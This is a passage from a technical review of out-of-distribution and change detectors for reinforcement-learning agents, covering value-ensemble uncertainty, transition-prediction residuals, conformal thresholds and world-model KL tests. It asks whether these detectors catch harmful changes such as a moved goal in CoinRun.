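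The LunarLander result is the best evidence in this early work that value uncertainty responds when only the goal moves, but two features made the change easy to detect. The network received the pad's coordinates as numbers, so a simple range check would have caught every pad from the third configuration onwards. The pad also moved during training, so the agent had to learn to use its coordinates, whereas a CoinRun agent that always finds the coin at the far right doesn't need to learn where the coin is. Neither environment tested included a nuisance change, so the results do not measure selectivity.

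### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) used the variance across several critics to detect changes in a simulated robot's mass, friction and initial noise. In tests on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the existing ensemble methods PBRL and RORL failed to separate familiar masses from unfamiliar ones. Two other existing ensemble methods, EDAC and DARL, separated them only at some stages of training.

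Their own method, UARL, separated them at every stage. It trains the critics on a second set of data from a modified simulator, with an extra loss term:

$$\sum_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(Q_i(s,a) - (r + \gamma Q_i(s',a'))\big)^2}{2\delta^2}\right)$$

The term is largest when critic $Q_i$ matches its usual training target, so minimising it pushes the critics away from their targets on the modified data. The constant $\delta$ sets how far they have to move.

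The designer therefore chooses in advance which changes will raise the score. If critics are trained this way on heavier robots, their value estimates should differ when a robot gains weight, whether or not the weight makes the policy worse. In principle, the same method could make the estimates differ for moved coins but not for new backgrounds, if the designer put levels with moved coins in the modified data and levels with new backgrounds in the ordinary data. But a designer who can generate levels with moved coins could also train the agent on them.

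Danesh and colleagues also used the critics' variance to decide whether a policy was ready for ANYmal-D, a real four-legged robot. They ran a safe controller on the robot ten times and computed the variance on the recordings. It was too high for a policy trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body. They widened the range to 3 kg and trained further, and the variance fell below an updated threshold. The robot then carried a 3 kg payload over three kinds of floor without failing, but this does not show that the rejected policy would have failed. In simulation, lower variance went with higher return over successive rounds of training. But training can both lower the variance and improve the policy, so this correlation does not show that variance distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones.

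*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) includes the recent test closest to the question of moved goals. An agent moved through a grid with four coloured doors at random positions and was given the colour of the door it should open. It had learned from recordings of a policy that was expert at most tasks but systematically failed at some, such as opening doors in the north wall. At the start of an episode, the agent could reject some of the colours and then had to attempt one of the rest, so a good uncertainty estimate should raise its average return.

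| Method for choosing which tasks to reject | Average return, grids up to size 5 | Average return, grids up to size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Random network distillation with an added prior | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| 3 value networks with random priors | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| 15 value networks with random priors | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| 35 value networks with random priors | 10.58 | 6.53 |
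| Universal value-function uncertainties | 10.54 | 6.72 |

Random network distillation trains one network to reproduce the output of a fixed random network, and treats the remaining error as a sign of novelty. Its basic form did worse than random rejection. Most combinations of task and layout appeared in the recordings, so the novelty of the first state did little to predict whether the agent would succeed. Value uncertainty also depends on where the policy will go next. It can be high in a familiar state if the policy is about to take actions that the recordings don't cover.

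The last method in the table gets a similar measure from a single model. It fixes a random network $g$ and defines the reward $g(s,a) - \gamma g(s',a')$, for which $g$ is the correct value function. A second network learns the value of this reward from the recordings. Its error stays large where the data do not cover the policy's future path. Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble.

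These results suggest that value uncertainty can distinguish goals an agent can reach from goals it can't, even when both look familiar. However, the agent in this test was told its goal, and the recordings covered many goals. A moved coin is harder to detect this way because the coin was always at the end of the level in the training data.

Several estimates can also agree where no data support them. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found that on a simple regression task, both an ordinary ensemble and a model with random priors built from standard neural networks lost their spread in the gaps between clusters of training points. An agent trained with coins at two positions might likewise show too little uncertainty about a coin halfway between them.

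They found a second problem with using random priors to learn values. Training compares estimates at successive steps, so the prior $g$ adds a false reward of $\gamma g(s',a') - g(s,a)$. Learning the real reward and the prior's contribution separately improved the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar states in a simulated cart-and-pole task, and made uncertainty follow the error in the value estimates more closely. The environment did not change, and they labelled states as familiar or unfamiliar by how often the policy visited them, so this AUROC measures only the detection of rarely visited states.

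When an ensemble's average value estimate is mistakenly high, the variance among its estimates can reveal the error. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a language model planning a robot's actions sometimes proposed impossible ones, such as picking up a table, and some of these received mistakenly high values. The variance was about ten times as large for impossible actions as for familiar ones. But the designers set the detection thresholds using 100,000 invalid examples for each skill, so they already knew what an invalid request looked like.

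There is little evidence on how value ensembles compare with other families of detector. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) evaluates eight detectors, but none uses value estimates, and its ensemble score measures disagreement between predictions of the next state.

### When every estimate relies on the same proxy

The average squared error of an ensemble has two parts. If $V$ is the true value and $\bar{V}$ the mean of the estimates $V_k$, then

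$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(V_k - V)^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(V_k - \bar{V})^2}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{(\bar{V} - V)^2}_{\text{shared error}}$$

A detector can compute the disagreement but not the shared error, which depends on the unknown true value. Suppose all five heads learned to give high values near the right end of the corridor. After the goal moves to cell 1, they still give 6.9, 7.0, 7.1, 7.0 and 7.0. The variance is 0.004, exactly as in training, so the detector raises no alarm. But the policy now earns −20, so the shared error is $27^2 = 729$.

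Variance between value estimates cannot be used to detect a change when every estimate ignores the feature that changed. For example, if all the estimates depend on the distance to the end wall and not on the coin, moving the coin changes none of them, so their variance stays the same. Networks with the same architecture, trained on the same levels, are likely to favour similar features. Bootstrap masks do not solve the problem, because the coin is at the far right in every subset of the levels.

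The CoinRun critic fits this explanation, since its value estimates were highest near the end wall whether or not a coin was in view. Langosco and colleagues also mapped how strongly each pixel influenced those estimates. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the coin did stand out occasionally, and they allow that it may have mattered somewhat to the critic.

The comparison with and without a coin used average estimates, so it does not show how much several critics would disagree about one image. One critic might value a displaced coin slightly more and another slightly less. The agents misgeneralized consistently across training runs with different random seeds, which is indirect evidence that the critics would agree. A direct test would train several CoinRun critics and compare their variance on two sets of matched images, one with the coin moved and one with a new background.

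Even a good measure of the critic's uncertainty could miss the actor's mistakes, because the actor and critic in these agents learned different proxies even though they shared most of their network.

Random priors might restore some sensitivity to the coin. A fixed random network can respond to a coin in a new place regardless of what the critics have learned, and the critics haven't been trained to cancel that response. But the random network would also respond to a new background, probably more strongly, because the background fills much more of the image.

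A more selective approach would be to train separate critics on different levels. Randomizing the coin's position in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, so a designer could include such levels in the training of only half the critics. If those critics learned to value the coin and the others learned to value the end wall, their estimates would differ when the coin moved. There would be no similar reason for their estimates to differ when the background changed. But the designer would have to know beforehand that the coin's position mattered.

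## Detecting change from errors in predicted transitions

A detector can also learn to predict how the environment responds to the agent, and raise an alarm when the response differs from its prediction. This method needs recordings of the agent from before any change, but no reward signal and no access to the agent's networks. The prediction residual is the difference between the next state the detector predicts and the one it observes. A weakened motor should raise the residual directly, because the same command now moves the robot less far. Moving the goal doesn't change the transition rule, so it is less obvious why the residual should rise.

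### Recurrent predictions and cumulative sums

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built a detector of this kind and a set of tests that later researchers reused. They trained a policy in each of seven simulated environments: CartPole, LunarLander, a two-link pendulum called Acrobot, and four robots that walk, hop or run. They then recorded 10,000 episodes in each unchanged environment. Each observation was a list of 4 to 28 numbers, such as positions and velocities.

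Danesh and Fern's model, the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), adapts a design from *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018), which used it to learn the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. The network takes a fraction, such as 0.9, as an extra input and outputs the value that the outcome should stay below with that probability. Random fractions between 0 and 1 therefore give random samples from the predicted distribution. Danesh and Fern trained one network per observed quantity to predict its next value, and added a memory layer that carries information from earlier steps.

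To predict further ahead, the network takes its own predictions as input. The score at time $t$ is the average distance between the observation and the samples that the model predicted for it $\Delta$ steps earlier:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{Me}\sum_{i=1}^{Me}\lVert o_t - \hat{o}_t^{(i)}\rVert_1$$

Here $e$ is the number of separately trained models (five), $M$ is the number of samples from each (eight), and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over all observed quantities.

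A CUSUM rule turns the scores into alarms. In the form that Nasvytis and colleagues use, it keeps a running sum that never falls below zero,

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar{A})$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average score on unchanged data. If the normal average is 1 and a change raises it to 1.2, the sum grows by about 0.2 per step and passes a threshold of 4 after about 20 steps. A detector that waited for a single score above 2 might never raise an alarm.

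The tests introduced one of eight changes at a random point in each episode. Four corrupted the sensors: random noise, a reading stuck at zero, a reading multiplied by a constant, and a slowly growing error. The other four altered the dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, different gravity, and different masses, lengths or motor power. Danesh and Fern avoided changes that made the agent fall or crash soon afterwards, because such failures are trivial to detect.

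The table compares the average return under each group of changes with RIQN's AUROC for predictions one step ahead.

| Environment | Return, unchanged | Return, sensor changes | Return, dynamics changes | AUROC, sensor changes | AUROC, dynamics changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 435 | 409 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| LunarLander | 214 | 147 | 104 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Ant | 3,297 | 2,186 | 2,009 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
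| Walker2D | 2,241 | 1,698 | 1,450 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

In all seven environments, the dynamics changes reduced the agent's return more on average than the sensor changes did. They were also harder to detect in every environment except Walker2D, so the residual did not rise in proportion to the lost return. The testers chose the strength of each change, so this isn't a controlled comparison. It also measures only the fall in return, part of which might have been unavoidable for any policy.

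RIQN's average delay in raising an alarm ranged from 2.6 to 7.3 steps after the change, but it also raised alarms on 7 to 17 per cent of normal steps. A detector that raised alarms at random on 10 per cent of steps would take only ten steps on average to raise one, so the short delays are weak evidence of detection. Danesh and Fern consider false-alarm rates of this size too high for practical use and call for improvement by orders of magnitude.

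Two of their design choices clearly helped. Replacing the memory with a fixed window of recent observations lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78 in Acrobot and from 0.87 to 0.80 in Ant. Using five models instead of one raised AUROC in every environment. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead improved detection of slow sensor drift but made it harder to detect a sensor that had shut down, so the best prediction horizon depended on the change.

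### The smallest error among sampled next states

RIQN predicts from past observations alone, without the agent's actions. It therefore learns the environment and the policy together, and its error can rise when only the agent's behaviour changes. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues published in 2023, takes the current state and action as input. It consists of several neural networks trained on transitions from the unchanged environment, each of which outputs a probability distribution over the next state. The detector draws samples from these distributions and uses the error of the closest one as its score:

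$$A_t = \min_{i}\; d\big(s_{t+1},\, \hat{s}_{t+1}^{(i)}\big)$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the observed and sampled states.

The smallest error across samples matters when an action can have several normal outcomes. Suppose an object normally ends up at position 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the model draws four samples: 0, 0, 10 and 10. If the object lands at 10, the average error is 5 and the smallest is 0. If it lands at 5, which never happened in training, the average and smallest errors are both 5, so only the smallest error distinguishes the two cases. But a single stray sample near an abnormal state is enough to hide the change.

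According to Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM tied with RIQN on Danesh and Fern's sensor changes in tests by Haider and colleagues, and it beat the other detectors in almost every environment on new changes to the dynamics. The tests with changed dynamics used CartPole, the running robot HalfCheetah, and the simulated arms Reacher, which reaches for a target, and Pusher, which pushes an object.

Nasvytis and colleagues ran PEDM again on CartPole and Reacher, with mild and severe versions of five changes: scaled actions, noisy actions, a constant offset added to the actions, a different body mass and an outside force. On CartPole, AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00 for the severe versions and 0.59 to 0.82 for the mild ones. Alarms for the severe versions came within three steps on average.

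In experiments by Boult and colleagues, a stronger push in CartPole also raised the prediction error, but their agent balanced the pole as well as before. Part of PEDM's success on scaled actions could therefore come from detecting a nuisance change. The two groups used different agents, so settling this would require measuring regret for the policy used in PEDM's tests.

The Reacher results show how AUROC can be misleading. It was at least 0.95 for four of the five severe changes, yet in three of those four the alarm took more than 190 steps on average, in episodes of about 200 steps. One possible reason is that Nasvytis and colleagues reported the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so scores that fell reliably after a change counted as successful detection, but the cumulative sum responds only to scores that rise. Reporting the larger value also means that none of their AUROC values can be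 below 0.5.

### A conformal threshold and its guarantee

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) aimed to detect both altered transition rules and states that the agent rarely met in training. They used networks called conditional variational autoencoders to compress the next state $s_{t+1}$ into a short code and then reconstruct it. Both steps also use the current state $s_t$. The autoencoders train on transitions that the finished policy produces in the training environment. They learn to reconstruct common transitions well, so a high reconstruction error indicates a rare one.

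The detector runs five autoencoders, each of which gives a mean squared error $r_i$. To set the threshold, the designer runs the policy for $M$ further steps in the training environment, collects the errors of all $N$ autoencoders and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a chosen $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the threshold $q$ is the error at position $\delta MN$ in this list. The detector raises an alarm if none of the five new errors is below $q$:

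$$\text{alarm} \iff \min_i r_i \ge q$$

This procedure comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use the ranks of past errors to make statements about future ones. Prashant and colleagues claim that it guarantees a true-positive rate of $1-\delta$, meaning that the detector catches at least that share of the changed transitions. The calibration data cannot support this claim, because all of them come from the training environment. They support a statement about false alarms. For an unchanged transition,

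$$P(\text{alarm}) \le 1-\delta$$

approximately, if new errors are exchangeable with the calibration errors, meaning that their order carries no information. Consecutive steps of an episode generally violate this condition, so even the limit on false alarms is only a guide.

Suppose a designer wants to detect 95 per cent of changed transitions and sets $\delta = 0.05$. The threshold is then the fifth percentile of normal errors, so a single autoencoder would flag about 95 per cent of normal transitions. It would flag at least as large a share of changed transitions if we assume that the change never makes errors smaller. With five autoencoders, an alarm requires all five errors to reach the threshold. If the errors were independent, this would happen in $0.95^5$, or 77 per cent, of normal transitions. The rate would be the same for a change that left the errors as they were, well below the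 designer's target of 95 per cent. With $\delta = 0.99$, false alarms should affect at most about 1 per cent of transitions, but there is no guaranteed minimum share of changes detected.

The experiments used 2,000 episodes in each of four environments. Half were unchanged, a quarter had randomly perturbed actions, and a quarter had new physical parameters such as gravity, wind or pole length. The ranges for these parameters included the training values, so some "changed" episodes may have been almost normal. In the unchanged episodes, the detectors also had to separate frequently visited states from rare ones, such as those with very high velocities. The table gives AUROC for the new detector, PEDM, and a dropout version of Sedlmeier and colleagues' value-uncertainty method.

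| Environment | Rare states, autoencoders | Rare states, value uncertainty | Altered transitions, autoencoders | Altered transitions, PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.762 | 0.648 |
| Ant | 0.936 | 0.877 | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.733 | 0.706 |
| CartPole | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.747 | 0.691 |

The autoencoders detected altered transitions better than PEDM in all four environments. But they detected rare states under the normal rules even better, so a high score often means that the agent is in a rare state. Value uncertainty detected rare states about as well, but on changed physical parameters its AUROC was only 0.38 to 0.67, compared with 0.70 to 0.86 for the autoencoders. The comparison is somewhat unfair to value-uncertainty methods in general, because it used dropout, which had already performed badly in Sedlmeier and colleagues' own tests.

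### Predicting forwards and backwards

A large residual is ambiguous. The transition may be abnormal, or it may be one that the model always finds hard to predict, such as a robot's foot striking the ground. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the two with a second model that works backwards. Their detector, ACTI, has a forward model $q_f$ of the next state given the current state and action, and a reverse model $q_r$ of the current state given the next state and the same action. If a transition is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should largely cancel in the difference:

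$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

ACTI then measures how far this contrast lies from its normal value at the same point in an episode, in units of the normal spread:

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}$$

The final score is the average of $z_t$ over the last 20 steps. If the contrast at step 100 is normally 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, values of 3.5 and 0.5 both give $z = 3$. In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, using deviations in either direction gave an AUROC of 0.92, while the raw contrast gave 0.49.

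Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies in each of six environments: LunarLander, Acrobot, HalfCheetah, Ant, Humanoid and the simplified Breakout. For each policy, 30 unchanged episodes served to train the two models, 20 to measure the normal profile and 20 to set the threshold. The main comparison used the benchmark OOD-RL-Bench and four kinds of change, each at five strengths:

- random noise added to the observations
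- observed values randomly set to zero
- a sudden shift in the average and spread of the observations
- an actuator that stays stuck on an earlier command.

They compared each score with the score at the same time step in an unchanged twin episode, so ordinary drift during an episode could not count as detection.

| | ACTI | PEDM |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, average of six environments | 0.958 | 0.917 |
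| AUROC, weakest changes | 0.923 | 0.827 |
| Unchanged steps flagged when 95 per cent of changed steps are detected | 12.8% | 22.0% |
| Average detection delay | 11.1 steps | 12.5 steps |
| Time to score one transition | 1.7 microseconds | 222 microseconds |

ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen detectors and was about 127 times as fast as PEDM. The difference in delay was not statistically significant. Other changes, which could be tested only in some environments, were harder to detect. When the recorded observations arrived several steps late, ACTI's AUROC was about 0.68 in both LunarLander and Breakout.

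The backward model added no measurable benefit. In a planned comparison, Mittag and colleagues tested ACTI against ACTI-Forward, which has the same forward model, calibration and averaging but no backward model. ACTI-Forward's AUROC was 0.002 higher, which was not a statistically significant difference. It also raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner and had a slightly larger area under the precision-recall curve, and both differences were significant. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend ACTI-Forward. They suggest that comparing each score with its normal value at the same time step had already removed much of the difficulty that the backward model was meant to cancel.

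Simpler features account for the good results. Averaging over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised AUROC by 0.040 but added four steps of delay. Giving the models the agent's action raised AUROC by 0.010, and calibrating each time step separately raised it by 0.009. A designer who already has a forward model could easily adopt all three.

In three of the four main tests, the change could not have reduced the agent's reward, because the testers altered the stored observations after recording a normal episode. The agent had already acted on the correct observations. Only the stuck actuator affected the agent while it was running. A corrupted camera might well cause a deployed robot to make mistakes, but these three tests did not measure that effect.

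### Summarising sequences without predicting transitions

One-step prediction errors can miss a change that appears only in the order of observations. Nasvytis and colleagues built tests around this weakness. Their agents trained with random noise that was independent from step to step. At a random point in a test episode, the noise became correlated over time while keeping its magnitude:

$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

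With $\phi = 0.95$, each noise value keeps 95 per cent of the previous one and adds a new random part $\varepsilon_t$, much as a smudge on a lens distorts successive images in a similar way. In a second version, each value depends on the one two steps earlier. The simplest test contained only this noise. A model trained on independent noise can do no better than predict its average, and the size of its errors stays the same when the noise becomes correlated. PEDM's AUROC was 0.51 in the first version and 0.50 in the second.

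Their own detector, DEXTER, analyzes the last ten observations together. For each observed quantity, it computes several hundred statistics, including the minimum, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. A separate isolation forest then scores each quantity, and DEXTER averages the scores. An isolation forest consists of many trees that repeatedly split the training data at random values. An unusual point tends to end up alone after only a few splits, so a short path through the trees gives a high anomaly score.

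DEXTER had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.83 in the noise-only test. It did best in 17 of 18 tests with noise added to the agent's observations and in 11 of 12 with noise added to the state itself. With noisy observations in CartPole, its cumulative-sum version raised an alarm after 13 to 23 steps on average, compared with 79 to 199 steps for PEDM using the same rule.

Results were more mixed for the older kinds of change. DEXTER beat PEDM on nine of the ten mild changes in CartPole and Reacher, while PEDM won on nine of the ten severe ones. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to the longer window that DEXTER needs, and propose combining the two methods. In these tests, they used reward only to set the strength of the original noise, choosing levels at which agents trained with it earned about 1, 25 or 50 per cent less. They did not report how much the later change in correlation reduced the agents'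 reward.

DEXTER is also slow. In Mittag and colleagues' measurements, scoring one transition typically took 18 milliseconds, about 10,000 times as long as with ACTI. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduced the hundreds of statistics to two per observed quantity. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value $x_w$ is to the earlier ones:

$$k = c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w - x_i)^2\right)$$

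The constants $c$ and $\sigma$ set the scale and sensitivity. As in DEXTER, one isolation forest per quantity turns these features into a score. Aljaafari and colleagues report about 600 times less computation and an average gain in accuracy of about 5 percentage points over strong earlier detectors. They conclude that many kinds of anomaly affect simple statistics in similar ways. If so, it may be hard to tell from a high score which kind of change occurred, and therefore whether it matters.

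### When only the goal moves

Danesh and Fern, Nasvytis and colleagues, Prashant and colleagues, and Mittag and colleagues did not test a moved goal, and the published descriptions of PEDM's tests do not include one. The standard test suites that Aljaafari and colleagues describe change only observations, actions and physics. Prashant and colleagues explicitly assume that each state's reward stays the same.

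The nearest thing to such a test is a check by Mittag and colleagues, who changed only the recorded rewards. The scores of all fifteen detectors did not change, because none of them takes rewards as input. A simple cumulative-sum detector that did use rewards reached an AUROC of 0.96 for the strongest change. The unchanged scores do not apply directly to the case of a visibly moved goal, which changes the state but not the reward rule.

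If the transition rule is intact, the average squared residual of a model $f$ has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s' - f(s,a)\rVert^2 = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(s' \mid s,a)}_{\text{randomness of the environment}} + \underbrace{\lVert \mathbb{E}[s' \mid s,a] - f(s,a)\rVert^2}_{\text{error of the model}}$$

The randomness in the residual at a given state and action is the same as in training. The model's error depends on how well it learned that input, and should be small where training data were plentiful. The residual can therefore rise only because the agent has reached inputs that the model learned poorly or now spends more time in places that were always hard to predict. Neither the randomness nor the model's error includes the reward or the loss from the agent's action.

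The seven-cell corridor shows how much detection depends on the model. The state consists of the agent's cell, the goal's cell and a number for the wall colour. Every training episode starts with the values 4, 7 and 0, and new paint changes the colour to 6. Two models could both predict the training data perfectly. Both predict that a step to the right adds 1 to the agent's cell. The first predicts that the goal and the colour stay as they are, while the second always predicts a goal in cell 7 and a colour of 0, as in training. The last column of the table is for a detector like DEEDEE that uses only the agent's last three positions.

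| Change | Regret | Error, first model | Error, second model | First unusual sequence of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls recoloured | 0 | 0 | 6 | None |
| Goal moved to cell 1 | 27 | 0 for three steps, then 1 | 6 for three steps, then 7 | On the fourth step |
| Goal moved to cell 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |

The second model raises an immediate alarm for the moved goal, but an equally large one for the paint. The two alarms are equal only because of the number chosen for the new colour. With a value of 60, the paint would score ten times as high as the moved goal did at first. The model also makes an error when the goal moves harmlessly to cell 6.

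The first model makes no error until the agent pushes against the wall in cell 7. In training, the episode always ended on arrival there, so the model has no data on what happens next and wrongly predicts cell 8. The sequence detector also responds at this point, because the normal three-step sequences are 4, 5, 6 and 5, 6, 7, and the agent has now produced 6, 7, 7. By then the agent has made four wrong moves. If the alarm triggered a backup controller that turned the agent round, the agent could still reach cell 1 on the tenth step and earn 0 instead of −20. The late alarm would then save 20 of the 27 points.

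Both of these detectors flag the harmful change in the table and ignore the two harmless ones. This works because the failure takes the agent somewhere new, which not all failures do. In the earlier case where a second, more valuable goal appears in cell 1, the agent still takes its usual route to cell 7, so its sequence of positions is normal despite a regret of 20. A harmless detour through unfamiliar cells would trigger an alarm even though the agent lost no reward.

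Some published designs resemble the first model. ACTI predicts the change in each quantity instead of its new value. A goal that stays still during an episode has a change of zero wherever it is, so ACTI would detect that the goal had moved only if its unfamiliar position disturbed the model's other predictions. An isolation forest chooses each split between the lowest and highest values in its training data. If the goal was always in the same cell during training, the forest for the goal's position has nothing to split and gives every new position the same score. With both designs, detection would depend largely on what the agent does after the goal has moved.

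A CoinRun agent that runs past a displaced coin should eventually produce evidence of the change, because the character then stays at the end wall, where a training episode would have ended. A transition model might make larger errors there, and a sequence detector might flag the repeated positions, but both signals would come only after the agent had passed the coin.

Before that point, combining a transition model with value uncertainty may not help. Prashant and colleagues distinguish four cases by whether value uncertainty is high or low and whether the observed transition is likely or unlikely. They label a transition normal when it is likely and the value estimates agree. An agent running past a displaced coin could meet both conditions, because running still works as before and several critics might all have learned to value the end wall.

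## Detecting change with a learned world model

Some agents already contain a model that could be used to detect change. Dreamer, a family of reinforcement-learning methods, learns a world model that predicts future observations and rewards, then trains the policy mostly on sequences the model generates. These predictions usually go unused after training. Reusing them for detection takes little extra computation, and because they include rewards, they might seem more likely than a plain transition model's predictions to single out the changes that matter for reward.

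### The latent state with and without the current image

DreamerV2, the second version, summarises the past in a history vector $h_t$. A recurrent network updates this vector at every step from the previous history, the previous latent state and the last action:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The latent state $z_t$ is a compact code for the current situation. One network computes a distribution over it, $p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, from the history $h_t$ and the current image $x_t$. Another computes $p(z_t \mid h_t)$ from the history alone, so it has to predict what the image will show. Other networks use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. The policy also takes $h_t$ and $z_t$ as input and never receives the image directly.

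Training reduces the errors in the image and the reward, and it pulls the two distributions over $z_t$ together. The measure of their difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$KL[P \,\|\, Q] = \sum_z P(z) \ln \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and large when $Q$ gives a low probability to values that are likely under $P$. If $P$ is the model's estimate with the image and $Q$ is its estimate without it, the divergence measures surprise, meaning how much the image changes the estimate.

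### A threshold computed from the model

A simple detector would raise an alarm when surprise passes a fixed threshold, but choosing the threshold requires some idea of how large the changes will be. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, compute a new limit for every image instead. They run the same networks again with an empty history $h_0$, which gives four distributions:

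| Name | Distribution | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| $P$ | $p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ | History and image |
| $Q$ | $p(z_t \mid h_t)$ | History only |
| $R$ | $p(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)$ | Image only |
| $N$ | $p(z_t \mid h_0)$ | Neither |

The detector treats an image as normal as long as

$$KL[P \,\|\, Q] \;\le\; KL[P \,\|\, N] - KL[P \,\|\, R]$$

The right-hand side starts as a difference between two cross-entropies, $H(P,N) - H(P,R)$, where $H(P,Q) = -\sum_z P(z)\ln Q(z)$. It measures how much the image improves the estimate of $z_t$ when the model has no history. Each cross-entropy equals a KL divergence plus the entropy of $P$, and the entropy cancels. Writing both sides as averages over $P$ makes the test easier to interpret:

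$$\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\ln \frac{P}{Q}\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\ln \frac{R}{N}\right]$$

The left side is the information that the image adds to the history, and the right side is the information it would add without any history. In a familiar environment, a trained model can largely predict the image, so the left side is small. If the image contradicts the history, the left side can exceed the right, and the detector then raises an alarm.

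Suppose $z_t$ has only two values, "door open" and "door closed", and the agent has just turned the key. The table gives the probability of "open" under each distribution.

| Case | $P$ | $Q$ | $R$ | $N$ | Left side | Right side | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door opens as usual | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.252 | No |
| Door stays shut | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.146 | 0.252 | Yes |
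| Door opens, but the image alone suggests it is shut | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.037 | −0.426 | Yes |

In the third case, the alarm goes off even though the prediction from the history was correct. KL divergence cannot be negative, so a negative right side always triggers an alarm. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the inequality as a useful approximation, not a strict guarantee. Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the test can fail even when nothing has changed.

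The formula cannot trigger an alarm on an episode's first image, even if that image shows a goal that somebody moved before the episode started. The history is still empty at that point, so $Q$ equals $N$, $P$ equals $R$, and both sides equal $KL[P \,\|\, N]$. After the first image, the goal's new position is part of the history, and an alarm depends on how well the model carries an unfamiliar position forward.

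Zollicoffer and colleagues did not test CoinRun, which might be a more favourable case. Its view follows the character, so a displaced coin appears partway through the level, where the history gives little reason to expect it. A new background, by contrast, is visible from the first image. But the latent state would have to represent the coin, and the model might also predict an unfamiliar background badly at every step.

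### Results on grids, Atari games and simulated robots

Agents trained in unchanged environments then ran for 300 episodes in each changed one without further training. The environments were four Atari games, four simulated robots observed through images, and DoorKey, a small grid in which the agent needs a key to open the door to the goal. Most of the changes came from existing collections, including NovGrid for grids and HackAtari for Atari games.

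They compared the KL test with RIQN, Danesh and Fern's recurrent ensemble, and with a reconstruction baseline. The baseline decodes one image from $P$ and one from $Q$ and averages the pixel differences. Both RIQN and the baseline needed tuned thresholds.

The KL test had a false-positive rate of at most 0.01 in every environment. The reconstruction baseline's rate was nearly as low, at 0.03 in DoorKey and 0.04 in Boxing. RIQN's rate was 0.52 in DoorKey, averaged about 0.3 in the Atari games and the robot simulations, and reached 0.68 in Cartpole, so its short delays are little evidence that it detects changes quickly. The table shows some of the KL test's best and worst results, giving each AUROC followed by the average delay in steps.

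| Change | KL test | Reconstruction | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars turn black | ≥ 0.99 (≤ 0.01) | ≥ 0.99 (1.8) | ≥ 0.99 (2.6) |
| Freeway, cars turn invisible | ≥ 0.99 (≤ 0.01) | ≥ 0.99 (2.3) | 0.94 (2.9) |
| DoorKey, movement controls reversed | 0.99 (≤ 0.01) | 0.96 (0.1) | 0.89 (2.3) |
| DoorKey, lava around the goal | 0.73 (0.1) | 0.77 (0.2) | 0.76 (≤ 0.01) |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 0.71 (52.6) | 0.61 (22.5) | 0.51 (347.5) |
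| Cartpole, heavier pole | 0.80 (51.9) | 0.53 (45.4) | 0.92 (6.2) |
| Walker, mild image noise | 0.57 (17.6) | 0.41 (50.9) | 0.88 (2.7) |
| Quadruped, strong joint damping | 0.51 (112.9) | 0.42 (52.9) | 0.49 (103.0) |

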